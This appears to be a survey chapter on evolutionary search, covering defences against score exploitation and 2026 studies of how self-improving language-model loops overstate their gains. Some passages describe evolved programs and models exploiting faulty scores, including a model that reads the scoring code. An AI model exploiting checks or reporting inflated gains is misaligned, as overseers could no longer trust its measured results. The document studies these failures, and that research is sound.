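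The third set is necessary because choosing a program by its validation score also favours lucky programs. Suppose a run produces 100 programs that would each answer 80% of new cases correctly, and the validation set has 100 cases. Luck alone gives the validation scores a standard deviation of four percentage points. If the programs' errors are independent, the top scorer will get about 90% on the validation set but still average 80% on new cases.

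In early stopping, the experimenter measures error on the validation set during the run and keeps the program from the generation where it was lowest, even though later programs have better training scores. A single rise in validation error may be chance, so it is safer to continue the run for a while before going back to that program. Early stopping limits the damage from overfitting, but it can't produce a program better than those the run has already found.

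Held-out cases can also miss a failure that happens between them. The formula $1/(x-0.37)$ gives finite values at $x = 0, 0.1, 0.2$ and so on, but is undefined at 0.37. Dabhi and Chaudhary describe interval arithmetic, a check that needs no test cases and calculates bounds on the output of each step in a formula. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, then $x-0.37$ lies between −0.37 and 0.63. That range includes zero, so the algorithm can reject the formula. The check sometimes rejects a harmless formula. For example, it calculates that the denominator of $1/(x^2-x+1)$ lies between 0 and 2, although the true minimum is 0.75.

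The best evidence for held-out tests comes from program repair, where they exposed faults in GenProg patches that had passed every test used in the search. But held-out tests catch an exploit only if it fails on the held-out cases. The neural networks that learned to exploit the strict alternation of food and poison would have done just as well in held-out trials with the same alternation.

### Noise in the simulator

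Evolutionary robotics makes exploitation easy to measure, because an experimenter can evolve a controller in a simulator and then test it on a real robot. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, point out that most engineers know roughly what their simulator gets wrong and avoid relying on those inaccuracies. Nothing stops an optimization algorithm from exploiting a badly modelled effect that raises the score. The resulting loss of performance on the real robot is called the reality gap.

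In 1997 Nick Jakobi proposed hiding the unreliable features of a simulator in an "envelope of noise". Suppose the simulated floor has a friction of 0.6, while the real value could be anything from 0.4 to 0.8. One gait covers 1.3 metres if friction is within 0.02 of 0.6 and 0.2 metres otherwise, while another covers 1.0 metre on any floor. With friction fixed at 0.6, the first gait scores higher. If the simulator draws friction uniformly between 0.4 and 0.8 for each trial, the first gait averages only 0.31 metres and the second scores higher. The noise turns part of the simulator's systematic error into random error, which averaging can reduce.

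*Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* (2020) similarly argues that a design that keeps its behaviour under large disturbances in simulation will probably also keep it in the real world.

Jakobi's method had some success with a controller for a six-legged robot. Its weakness is that the experimenter must know which features to vary and by how much. Varying the friction does not compensate for a fault in the simulated motors, and varying it too widely rejects gaits that would work on every real floor. Mouret and colleagues object that Jakobi gave no general procedure for these choices, so the method often takes many experiments and much fine-tuning. They consider it hard to know what noise to add for legged walking.

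### Learning where the simulator is wrong

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux developed an alternative, the transferability approach, in which the algorithm learns which simulated results are unreliable. They tested it on a four-legged robot with eight motors. Two numbers determined the robot's gait, and the score was the distance it covered in ten seconds. When they evolved gaits only in simulation, the best ones averaged 1.29 metres in the simulator but 0.41 metres on the robot.

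With only two numbers to vary, the researchers could map nearly the whole problem, using 5,500 trials on the robot and 5,500 in the simulator. The simulated landscape had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one important peak. In one corner of the map, gaits did very well in simulation and very badly on the robot. Many other gaits covered more than 0.9 metres in both. The simulator was therefore accurate enough for some good gaits, but the search needed a way to stay among them.

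The method works as follows:

1. Run a few gaits both in the simulator and on the robot, and measure how far the two paths differ.
2. Fit a model that predicts this difference from the simulated behaviour. Here the inputs were the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre and its final heading.
3. Evolve gaits for two objectives, a long simulated distance and a small predicted difference.
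4. Every 20 generations, run one more gait on the robot, choosing the one least like the rest of the population, and refit the model.
5. At the end, take the gait with the longest simulated distance among those the model rates as sufficiently reliable.

The robot runs in step 4 are a form of evolution control, but they correct a model of the simulator's errors and not a model of the score. The model itself can be crude. Mouret and colleagues averaged the measured differences, giving more weight to similar gaits. Suppose a new gait is at distance 1 from a tested gait whose paths differed by 0.1 metres, and at distance 2 from one whose paths differed by 0.9. If the weights fall with the square of distance, the predicted difference is

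$$\frac{1\times0.1+\tfrac14\times0.9}{1+\tfrac14} = 0.26 \text{ metres}.$$

Mouret and colleagues argue that a model predicting the real distance directly would have to capture the physics of a walking robot from a handful of robot trials, whereas a simple rule can often identify an untrustworthy simulation. For example, many simulated robots bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, and a limit on height is enough to detect them.

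*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports that the transferability approach, with about ten robot trials per run, produced gaits that covered about 1.1 metres on the robot and only slightly more in simulation. Evolving directly on the robot with 20 trials gave significantly worse gaits. So did using a surrogate fitted to the real distances, which was not significantly better than direct evolution. Adjusting the best gait from simulation on the robot for ten steps improved it, but it remained much worse than the gaits from the transferability approach.

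This was an easy problem, with two parameters and many good solutions. The method also missed the best real gaits, which covered about 1.5 metres, because it avoids whatever the simulator models badly, including gaits that would have worked. Researchers have since applied it beyond two-parameter gaits, to a walking humanoid and a damaged six-legged robot. But comparing simulation with reality can't expose a score that rewards the wrong thing in both. For example, the tall poles that scored well as "jumpers" by falling over would presumably fall over in reality too.

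### Tests that evolve against the candidates

When a fixed set of tests has gaps, another option is to search for the gaps. W. Daniel Hillis did this with sorting networks, which are fixed lists of comparisons that each swap the contents of two positions if they are in the wrong order. The aim is to sort any sequence with as few comparisons as possible. For 16 items, the record had fallen from 65 comparisons in 1962 to 60 in 1969.

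In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) first evolved sorting networks alone, in populations of 65,536 for up to 5,000 generations. Each network's score was the share of a random sample of tests that it sorted correctly. The best correct network had 65 comparisons. Populations tended to settle on an imperfect design and stop improving, and after a few generations most tests were too easy to show which of the good networks were better. A network that fails on 65 of the 65,536 possible sequences of zeros and ones passes all 15 tests in a random sample 98.5% of the time.

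Hillis then evolved the tests as well. Each member of a second population, the "parasites", was a group of 10 to 20 tests. Its score was the number of those tests that the network at the same place on a grid failed. If many networks shared a weakness, tests that exposed it spread, and those networks' scores fell. The best network now had 61 comparisons, one more than the record low.

The experiment is famous, but it is weak evidence for how much the parasites helped. Hillis writes that the runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but reports only each method's best result and not the number of runs. Every network started with 32 comparisons copied from the pattern shared by most of the best known designs. Hillis also tried varying the tests over time or from place to place without evolving them, but didn't report the results. Some of the gain may therefore have come from varying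 the tests, whether or not they evolved.

### Winning without improving

In coevolution, two populations evolve against each other, so a candidate's score depends on its current opponents. *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (2015) calls this score subjective fitness and identifies the central difficulty as how well it represents objective fitness, or quality by a fixed standard. In most games nobody can measure objective fitness, so Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack designed games with numbers for *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (2001), in which anyone can see it.

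Noble's *Co-evolutionary Design II* describes experiments whose simplest game used two populations of 25. Each candidate was a whole number from 0 to 100, and the higher number won. When each candidate faced 15 opponents from the other population, both populations climbed to the maximum. When each faced only one, the populations periodically lost contact with each other, a failure called disengagement. For example, if one population holds numbers around 70 and the other numbers around 30, every member of the first wins and every member of the second loses. Selection then can't distinguish better from worse in either population, so both drift until their ranges overlap again.

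Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, reduced it by rewarding tests for being moderately hard. Let $x$ be a test's number of victories divided by the best test's number. Its fitness is

$$\frac{2x}{\lambda}-\frac{x^2}{\lambda^2},$$

which is highest when $x=\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.75$, the most successful test gets 0.89 and one with three quarters as many victories gets 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the most successful test gets nothing. Cartlidge took the idea from natural parasites, which don't always benefit from being as deadly as possible. The virus that causes myxomatosis, for example, killed more than 99% of infected Australian rabbits at first and then became milder, because a virus that kills its host too quickly has less time to spread. The method reduced disengagement in number games and in more complex problems.

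In a second game, each candidate has ten numbers, and the number on which two opponents differ most decides the contest. Candidates specialized in a few numbers at a time, and none evolved to be good at all ten.

The third game reverses the rule, so that the number on which the opponents are *closest* decides the winner. Candidates can then beat each other in a cycle. The table shows an example for candidates with two numbers, adapted from Funes and Pujals's *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*. A candidate's objective fitness is the total of its two numbers.

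| Current candidate | Challenger that beats it | Deciding number | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | (0, 3) | Second, 3 against 2 | 5 | 3 |
| (0, 3) | (1, 1) | First, 1 against 0 | 3 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | (3, 2) | Second, 2 against 1 | 2 | 5 |

Each new candidate beats the one before it, but after three wins the search is back where it began. Two of the three wins lower the total. Noble reports that with ten numbers, this rule could lower objective fitness by more than chance drift would explain.

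A game that allows cycles doesn't always trap the search. Funes and Pujals analysed a hill climber that keeps a small random change if the new candidate beats the old one. They proved that its average direction depends on the average of all winning changes. In the two-number game above, that average points towards higher values of both numbers. If changes are spread evenly over a circle of radius 1, each accepted change adds about 0.12 to each number on average. The gain would be 0.30 if the higher total always won, so the possibility of cycles slows progress by more than half but doesn't stop it.

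The climber does worse in other games. If the winning changes balance exactly, it wanders at random, and larger populations don't help. In some games it moves steadily towards candidates that lose to their own ancestors. If the numbers have upper limits, it may approach the best candidate without ever reaching it.

Coevolution provably succeeds in some games. *A General Upper Bound for the Runtime of a Coevolutionary Algorithm* (Benford and Lehre, 2025) gives an upper bound, which holds with high probability, on the time one such algorithm needs to find an optimal strategy in games such as Nim. In these games an optimal player wins from any winning position against any opponent, so play has a fixed standard to approach.

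An experimenter can't detect these failures from a graph of wins, because the opponents change too. Playing the latest winners against those of earlier generations can expose a cycle, but not a weakness that every generation shares. Hillis had a better check, because running a network on all 65,536 sequences of zeros and ones settles whether it sorts correctly. Researchers are still studying these failures in problems without such a check. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) proposes a controller that adjusts a coevolutionary algorithm as it runs to keep it stable.

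### Tests chosen for accuracy

Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson also evolved the evaluation alongside the candidates, but rewarded it for accuracy. *Co-evolution of Fitness Maximizers and Fitness Predictors* defines a fitness predictor as a lightweight rule that estimates a candidate's true fitness. A predictor's own fitness depends on distinguishing good candidates from bad ones with little computation. In genetic programming, a predictor can be a small selection of the training cases.

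Suppose two programs solve 90 and 60 of 100 training cases. On one selection of five cases, they score 5 and 3. On another, which contains only the hardest cases, both score 0. Hillis's rule would favour the second selection because the programs fail every case in it. A predictor's score would favour the first, which ranks the programs correctly, so there is no incentive to make tests impossible.

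*Coevolution of Fitness Predictors* (Schmidt and Lipson, 2008) tested the method on symbolic regression. The method scaled well as problems became more complex, found solutions more reliably and reduced bloat. Because the predictors keep evolving, the experimenter doesn't have to train an accurate model or decide how accurate it should be before the search starts.

The algorithm still has to evaluate some programs in full to check which predictors are accurate. Even a perfect predictor only reproduces the full score, so if the training cases reward the wrong behaviour, the predictor will too.

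### Repairing the score after inspection

When evolution exploited a score, most experimenters looked at the winners, found and corrected the fault, and ran the search again. This works against almost any fault that a person can recognize, but the search may exploit another in the next run, as happened with the jumping creatures and Ofria's organisms.

Suppose a search is equally likely to end at the real solution or at any of nine exploits, and the experimenter removes each exploit on finding it. The real solution is equally likely to come first, last or anywhere between, so on average the experimenter repairs 4.5 faults before reaching it. Now suppose the experimenter recognizes an exploit only 80% of the time and accepts it otherwise. The probability of ending with the real solution is

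$$\frac{1}{10}\left(1+0.8+0.8^2+\dots+0.8^9\right) = 0.45.$$

The experimenter is therefore slightly more likely to accept an exploit than to reach the real solution. Recognizing 99% of exploits would raise the chance of reaching the solution to 96%. Some real exploits are harder to recognize than others, which lowers the chance of success because repairs remove the obvious ones and leave those that look most like solutions.

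A repaired score doesn't help the search find a solution, either, as the experiments with GenProg's corrected tests showed.

### What each defence needs

| Defence | What the experimenter needs | True fitness needed during the work? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | More cases with correct answers | No | Faults common to both sets |
| Noise in the simulator | Knowledge of what the simulator gets wrong | No | Faults nobody thought to vary |
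| Transferability | A real robot for a few trials | Yes | Exploits that also work on the robot |
| Evolving tests | A rule that marks any new test correctly | No | Errors in that rule, and cycles |
| Fitness predictors | Full evaluations of some candidates | Yes, if the full score is to be trusted | Errors in the full score |
| Repair after inspection | Someone who can recognize an exploit | Yes | Exploits that look like solutions |

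The defences marked "No" rely on knowledge that the experimenter already had. Anyone can check whether a list is in order, so Hillis could generate new tests without limit and grade every one correctly. Jakobi's method depends on earlier experience with real robots, and only a trial on the robot can show whether the noise covered the right features.

A search can succeed with few measurements of true fitness if the score is already accurate for many good candidates. In the walking experiment, about ten robot trials were enough to guide a search through roughly 8,000 simulated gaits, because the simulator was accurate for a large group of good gaits and its failures were easy to recognize. If it had been wrong about every good gait, the experimenters could have learned from the trials that its scores were unreliable, but they would have had to find a good gait on the robot itself.

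## How far do self-improving language-model systems overstate their gains?

A language model's performance depends on its instructions, the tools it can use and the code that runs it, and a language model can rewrite all three. In a self-improvement loop, a system proposes a change to one of them, scores the new version on a set of tasks, and keeps the change if the score rises. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent published in 2025, searches in a similar way over programs for scientific and algorithmic problems, using a language model to write the variants. When the score comes from a limited number of tasks, the winner's curse should apply, and several groups measured it in 2026.

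### A loop with 600 held-out questions

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied loops that improve a written instruction. Each loop starts from one sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 generations, the model reads the current instruction and four questions it got wrong, then writes four new versions. The loop scores the new versions on a fixed selection set and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction.

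The main experiment used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and each model both answered the questions and rewrote the instruction. The three tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before the first run, ran each setting eight times, and scored each final instruction on 600 held-out questions. The table gives the averages in percentage points.

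| Model and task | Score minus held-out accuracy, 16 selection items | Same, 256 items | True gain, 16 items | True gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction was statistically significant on every task except Banking77, where it fell just short of significance. On that task, the average reported improvement with 16 items was 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

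Errors in the starting instruction's score also affect the reported gain. If the starting instruction scored 5 points too low by chance, the reported gain is 5 points too large, on top of any inflation in the final score.

### Most later rewrites do harm

In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on the held-out questions, including those the loop rejected. On TREC, at least 75% of first-generation rewrites improved on the one-sentence starting instruction. After the first generation, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. These results changed little when a stronger model wrote the instructions.

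A small selection set can't reliably separate the few good rewrites of an instruction from the rest. With 16 questions, each question is worth about 6 percentage points, and the measured difference between two instructions has a standard error of roughly 4 to 11 points. With 256 questions, the standard error is 1 to 3 points.

Adopting only apparent improvements makes the error larger. If a rewrite is truly 8 points worse than the current instruction and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 8 points, the loop adopts the rewrite 16% of the time, when the error raises its score by more than 8 points. Rewrites adopted this way appear about 4 points better on average, so their scores overstate the change by about 12 points.

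The normal model of selection under noise predicted these errors fairly well. With 16 items, only 1 to 51% of the best rewrite's measured advantage over the others was real. Across all settings and set sizes, the model predicted this fraction with an average error of about 6 percentage points. For changes adopted in the first generation with 16 items, it predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, and Hu and Tang observed 9.1. It was much less accurate in some settings, such as Banking77, where it predicted 7.0 points and they observed 12.9.

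### How a lucky instruction gets locked in

An instruction with a true accuracy of 60% might by luck get 12 of 16 questions right, or 75%. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 68% will get about 11 right on average, so it will usually lose. Because the loop reuses the same 16 questions each generation, every later rewrite also has to beat 12, a possible effect that Hu and Tang call lock-in. If the loop drew new questions each generation, the first instruction would soon lose its advantage.

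The strength of lock-in depends on how much of the old version's luck a rewrite inherits. A rewrite that keeps most of the wording may get the same questions right by chance, in which case the old score doesn't prevent its adoption. With 16 items, the gains from changes adopted after an earlier change were overstated by 5.2 points on average, whereas the model predicts 9.7 for fresh questions. The smaller overstatement is consistent with lock-in but doesn't prove it.

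It is unclear whether lock-in does much harm. In the last ten generations, 16% of rewrites had higher held-out accuracy than the current instruction, while only 1.7% scored higher on the selection set. But most of those held-out improvements were below 1.8 points, which is within the error of the held-out test. In a small experiment on TREC with 64 items, drawing new questions each generation doubled the number of changes adopted and lowered the true gain from 21 to 14 points. The experiment had only three runs of each kind, but its result resembles the earlier one for evolution strategies, in which a parent's inflated score protected it from being replaced by children that were merely lucky.

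### Stricter rules did not help over whole runs

An obvious remedy is to demand stronger evidence before adopting a change. Hu and Tang compared three stricter rules with the simple one, keep-if-better:

- Select-then-confirm picks the best rewrite on half of the selection set and adopts it only if it also wins on the other half.
- McNemar's test looks only at questions that one instruction gets right and the other gets wrong, and adopts the rewrite if it wins significantly more of them than it loses.
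- A Bayesian rule uses earlier runs to estimate how often rewrites help, and shrinks each measured gain accordingly.

None of the alternatives to keep-if-better improved whole runs. With 16 items, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points below keep-if-better on average over the four settings, and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below. Neither average difference was statistically significant. McNemar's test reduced the true gain on TREC by 7 points with the smaller model and 12 with the larger.

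McNemar's test did so badly there because a rewrite had to show a large improvement to pass it. To reach the usual 5% level, a rewrite needs at least five wins and no losses, which on 16 items is an apparent improvement of 31 points. In eight runs with the smaller model, the test accepted two changes in total, while keep-if-better accepted 22. Four of those 22 were harmful, but keep-if-better kept the gains from the rest.

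The stricter rules did help when Hu and Tang tested single decisions on fresh questions. With 16 items, the Bayesian rule beat keep-if-better by 0.8 points per decision, mainly because it adopted fewer changes. This advantage disappeared over whole runs, possibly because lock-in already makes keep-if-better cautious.

Larger selection sets raised the true gain on TREC by about 10 points for the smaller model and 6 for the larger, but took sixteen times as many evaluations. They made no detectable difference on GSM8K, where no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points, or on Banking77, where the smaller model gained nothing with either set size. Larger sets score the rewrites more accurately, which helps only if some of the rewrites are improvements.

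### Good starting points and two prompt optimizers

A one-sentence instruction is easy to improve. When Hu and Tang ran the loop with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, the true gain on TREC was 37 to 39 points regardless of the selection set's size, and nearly all of it came in the first generation. They therefore restarted the loop from an instruction that an earlier run had produced.

They also tested two published prompt optimizers. GEPA evolves instructions by having a language model analyze failures, and returns the one that scores best on a validation set. MIPROv2 writes a fixed set of instructions, then searches among them. Both improved instructions for Qwen3.5-4B, using a 27-billion-parameter model to write the candidates. The table shows gains over the starting instruction in percentage points.

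| Search | Task | Reported, 16 items | True, 16 items | Reported, 256 items | True, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loop, good start | TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Simple loop, good start | Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, one-sentence start | TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, one-sentence start | Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, good start | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
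| GEPA, good start | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, one-sentence start | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, one-sentence start | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 items and a good start, almost all of the reported improvement was false, so a user who watches the validation score will badly misjudge progress. This doesn't discredit GEPA's published results, which come from separate test sets.

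The larger validation set doubled MIPROv2's true gain on TREC but had no detectable effect on GEPA's. MIPROv2 chose from almost the same instructions in both cases, so more accurate scores could only improve its choice. GEPA had a fixed number of evaluations, so it could test more candidates when it used fewer items for each. From the one-sentence start, it produced 91 candidates with 16 items each, compared with nine with 256. The extra candidates roughly made up for the less accurate scores, as they often do in genetic programming.

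### An audit with 64 fresh questions

Scoring the starting and current instructions on questions not used for selection can correct a loop's reported gain without changing its search. Hu and Tang used 64 such questions. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 selection items uses over 20 generations.

The audit removed the average bias of 10.8 points and cut the root-mean-square error of the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. But the average true gain in these runs was only 6.2 points, so one audit often can't distinguish a useful improvement from none. Measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

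Shrinking each adopted gain using the loop's own estimate of the noise also removed most of the average bias, and it needs no extra questions. It was less accurate for single runs, with a typical error of 10.7 points. It can't detect luck that all the rewrites share because the loop scores them on the same set of old questions.

The audit stays unbiased only if nobody uses its results for selection. A developer who audits ten self-improvement loops with equal true gains and reports the best result will overstate the gain by about 9 points.

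### False improvements and phantom learning

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) had already counted how many changes keep-if-better adopts without a real improvement. The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, 40 questions for selecting changes and 120 fresh ones for checking them. When no large improvement was available and the model's answers varied randomly, the loop adopted 13 to 21 changes per run on GSM8K, of which 72% to 100% brought no improvement on the fresh questions. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, but the largest ended where it began, so many of these false improvements were harmless. Hu and Tang saw a similar decline in their early runs but not in their pre-registered ones.

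PACE replaces the rule of keeping a rewrite whenever it scores better with a betting game. The test starts with one unit of money and bets half of what it has on the rewrite each time the current instruction and the rewrite differ in correctness. If the rewrite is the correct one, the money is multiplied by 1.5; otherwise it is halved. The loop adopts the rewrite if the money reaches 20. If the rewrite is no better than the current instruction, the game is at best fair, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in twenty, however often one checks.

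In a second set of runs, ZayxShawn put a harmful instruction into the prompt, so that removing it would bring a very large gain. PACE made that gain in every run and adopted no other change. These conditions suit a cautious rule, since there was one very large improvement to find and little else. Hu and Tang's TREC loops could improve in several smaller steps, and a cautious rule lost more there. They tested PACE only on single decisions. It adopts a rewrite only when wins outnumber losses by eight or more, which is uncommon on 16 questions. Its guarantee also covers only one candidate tested on fresh questions, not the best of four tested on reused ones.

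Noise can also create apparent learning in a model that hasn't changed. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied self-training, which changes a model's weights instead of its instructions. Before any training, they tested Qwen3-8B twice on the same 200 mathematics problems, with one answer per problem. On the second test, the model appeared to have learned six problems and forgotten nine. Most of the changes came from how the server batched requests, which can alter an answer even when the model is set to give its most likely one.

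They found the same fault in a common measure of new ability, which counts problems that a model never solved in 128 attempts before training but solved at least once in 128 attempts afterwards. Even without training, the model gained 7 of 25 hard problems by this measure. A problem that the model solves on average once in 200 attempts has a 53% chance of no success in the first 128 attempts and a 47% chance of at least one in the next 128.

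Xu and colleagues compared trained models with many repeated measurements of the original model. Of 22 problems that the original model almost never solved, three forms of self-training improved at most 2, while training on a stronger model's answers improved 8 to 11. Self-training also caused some real losses, making the model fail on about 90 to 105 of 1,163 medium-difficulty problems, compared with 8 from noise alone.

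### A better system or just more attempts?

A reported gain can also be real but come from something other than self-improvement. A harness consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code through which a model works on a task. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let three commercial models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini) evolve their harness over five rounds on 89 command-line tasks.

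A single attempt solved 67.6% of the tasks on average with the original harness and 69.7% with the evolved one, so evolution improved the harness by about 2 points. Counting a task as solved if any of the five rounds solved it raises the figure to 79.0%, but most of that further increase came from trying five times. Five attempts with the original harness solved 82.0%, or 87.1% if each attempt could learn from the one before. When the models had no tests to check which attempts had worked, the evolved harness did slightly worse than the original.

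Comparing harness evolution with repeated attempts is a little unfair to evolution, because a better harness could also help with new tasks, while repeated attempts have to start again on each one. Wang and colleagues found that the gains carried over to held-out tasks only to a limited extent. Evolving a harness for one task at a time worked much better in long games with unfamiliar rules and detailed feedback. With the same budget, it beat repeated refinement with a fixed harness by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and 11% on another set of games.

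### Scoring the winner again

Some studies measured the effect of checking only the final choice. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven open models on university-level mathematics and law questions. The highest score among the final candidates averaged 1 to 3 points above the reference value.

Only part of that difference is luck. The reference is a weighted average over all the final candidates, and the weights are nearly equal, so a prompt scoring 30% gets only 1.1 times the weight of one scoring 20%. The best prompt may really be better than that average. Zhang and colleagues also split the questions at random ten times, each time choosing the winner on one part and scoring it on the rest. This lowered the reported score by only 0.7 to 0.9 points, which is a better estimate of the winner's curse here.

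In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) evolved chains of small models that write and repair code. The best chain solved 106 of 164 problems in one test but averaged 98 over five, a drop of about 5 percentage points. Unevolved chains also dropped by 3 to 5 points, so selection can't fully explain the drop. During the search, each chain was tested on only 25 problems. The winner of one search solved 22 of them, but the winner of another, which solved 21, did better on the full set.

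Choosing the final version on separate data can also improve the result itself. In *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (2026), Michailidis, Tsouros and colleagues used a language model to rewrite formal descriptions of scheduling and similar problems so that a solver would finish sooner. Each search measured speed on eight training cases. The researchers then used eight other cases to choose among the versions that had each been the fastest so far at some point in the search, and kept the original if none was faster. This raised the average speed-up on a further 16 cases for all ten search methods tested.

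Select-then-confirm also used separate data but did not help, probably because it split a small set in half and could block a change at every generation. Michailidis and colleagues instead let the search run freely and used the extra cases only once. Their gains were also real, with average speed-ups between 1.55 and 2.26 times. But sampling rewrites independently, without evolution, gave a speed-up of 1.99 times and came third of the ten.

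### Small models and short instructions

The figure of 13 to 20 points comes from tests of small models, with instructions of at most a few paragraphs and 16 selection items. Hu and Tang did not test agents or evolved code, and their largest model had 27 billion parameters. The other audits of score inflation mostly used even smaller models. Only the harness study used leading commercial models, and it compared evolution with repeated attempts but did not measure how far selection scores exceed true performance.

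The size of the error depends on the number of tasks and on how often two versions of a system get different results, so using a larger model doesn't necessarily remove it. With a very capable model, two versions may differ on fewer tasks, but there is also less room for improvement. Qwen3.5-4B already solved 95% of the GSM8K problems, and GEPA with 16 validation items still reported a 6.2-point improvement for an instruction that was 0.9 points worse. Agents whose results vary from one attempt to the next add further noise.

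Some program searches have no such error because their scores are exact. For example, if a program can completely verify every candidate in a search for a shorter sorting network, the score is an exact count of comparisons.

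## Do deception, bloat and exploitation return when a language model writes the variants?

A score without noise rules out lucky winners, but not deception, bloat or exploitation. All three problems return to some degree when a language model writes the variants. Exploitation is the clearest case, partly because a model that can read the scoring code doesn't have to find faults in it by chance. Programs grow much less than they did in genetic programming, although many edits restore code that was deleted earlier. The evidence on deception is mostly indirect. Models tend to write the same few kinds of program, and an agent's score is a weak predictor of how good its descendants will be.

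### The same few structures

Whether a landscape is deceptive depends on which changes the variation step can make. Random mutation almost never escapes the five-bit trap, but a language model that can read the scoring rule could write 11111 immediately. The model will still miss a solution if it almost never writes programs of that kind or programs that lead to them.

*Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) measured how many kinds of program a language model produces by repeated rewriting. The programs steer an agent around a grid. In each of 150 chains, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rewrote a program, then rewrote the result, and so on for 300 steps. The researchers kept every valid rewrite, so there was no selection. They counted distinct programs and distinct structures, treating two programs as having the same structure if they differed only in details such as directions.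 For example, "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" has the same structure as "if there is a hazard on the right, move forward, otherwise turn right".

The model's median chain visited about 10 structures. Classical mutation, which replaces a random branch of a program with a new random one, visited about 143 from the same starting programs. Some of the model's chains ended up alternating between two programs.

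The results depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Chains averaged 140 structures when the prompt asked for "exploratory modifications", about as many as with classical mutation, but only 1.7 when it asked for "a small mutation". Part of the gap between the model and classical mutation may therefore come from asking the model for small changes, since classical mutation can replace most of a program in one step. But prompts with similar meanings sometimes gave very different results, so a developer can't easily predict which wording will keep a search varied.

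The number of structures also varied by model. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225, while Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as one. Reasoning increased variety in both models that Gurkan and colleagues tested with and without it. They ran only one chain per prompt for each model, so the ranking of models is uncertain.

A low count isn't necessarily bad, because most random programs are useless and a model that keeps to sensible ones may find a good solution sooner. The model in these chains also saw only the current program, so it had no record of the ones it had already written. Many evolutionary systems show the model some earlier attempts, but this can also narrow the search. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) found that when an evolutionary method chose which earlier designs a model saw, the model designed better but less diverse agents.

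### An agent's score and its descendants' scores

One way to preserve variety is to keep old versions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, did this with a coding agent that edits its own code. The language model inside the agent stays the same, and only the tools and procedures around it change. Each round has four steps:

1. Pick an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few children.
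2. Let it study its own failures, propose a new feature and add that feature to its code.
3. Test the new agent on programming tasks.
4. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which consists of tasks in existing software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. A version that always built on the latest agent did worse. That would be expected if some improvements start from lower-scoring agents, but it is weak evidence of deception, because that version also could not return to an earlier agent after a bad change. A search that always built on the best agent so far would have been a fairer comparison.

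Favouring high scorers as parents assumes that agents that code better are also better at improving themselves. In their survey of self-improving agents, *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn that a system can keep producing better agents without getting better at producing them.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested the assumption by comparing each agent's own score with the best score among its descendants. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system called SICA, the correlation was between 0.27 and 0.44. Their own system instead chooses parents by the results of the whole lineage:

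$$\text{estimate} = \frac{\text{tests passed by the agent and its descendants}}{\text{tests taken by the agent and its descendants}}.$$

Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its three children pass 4, 5 and 3. Agent B passes only 4, but its children pass 6, 7 and 7. Pooling each agent's results with its children's gives an estimate of 18/40 (45%) for A and 24/40 (60%) for B, so the system favours B even though A's own score is higher. Dairy breeders judge a bull by its daughters' milk for a similar reason.

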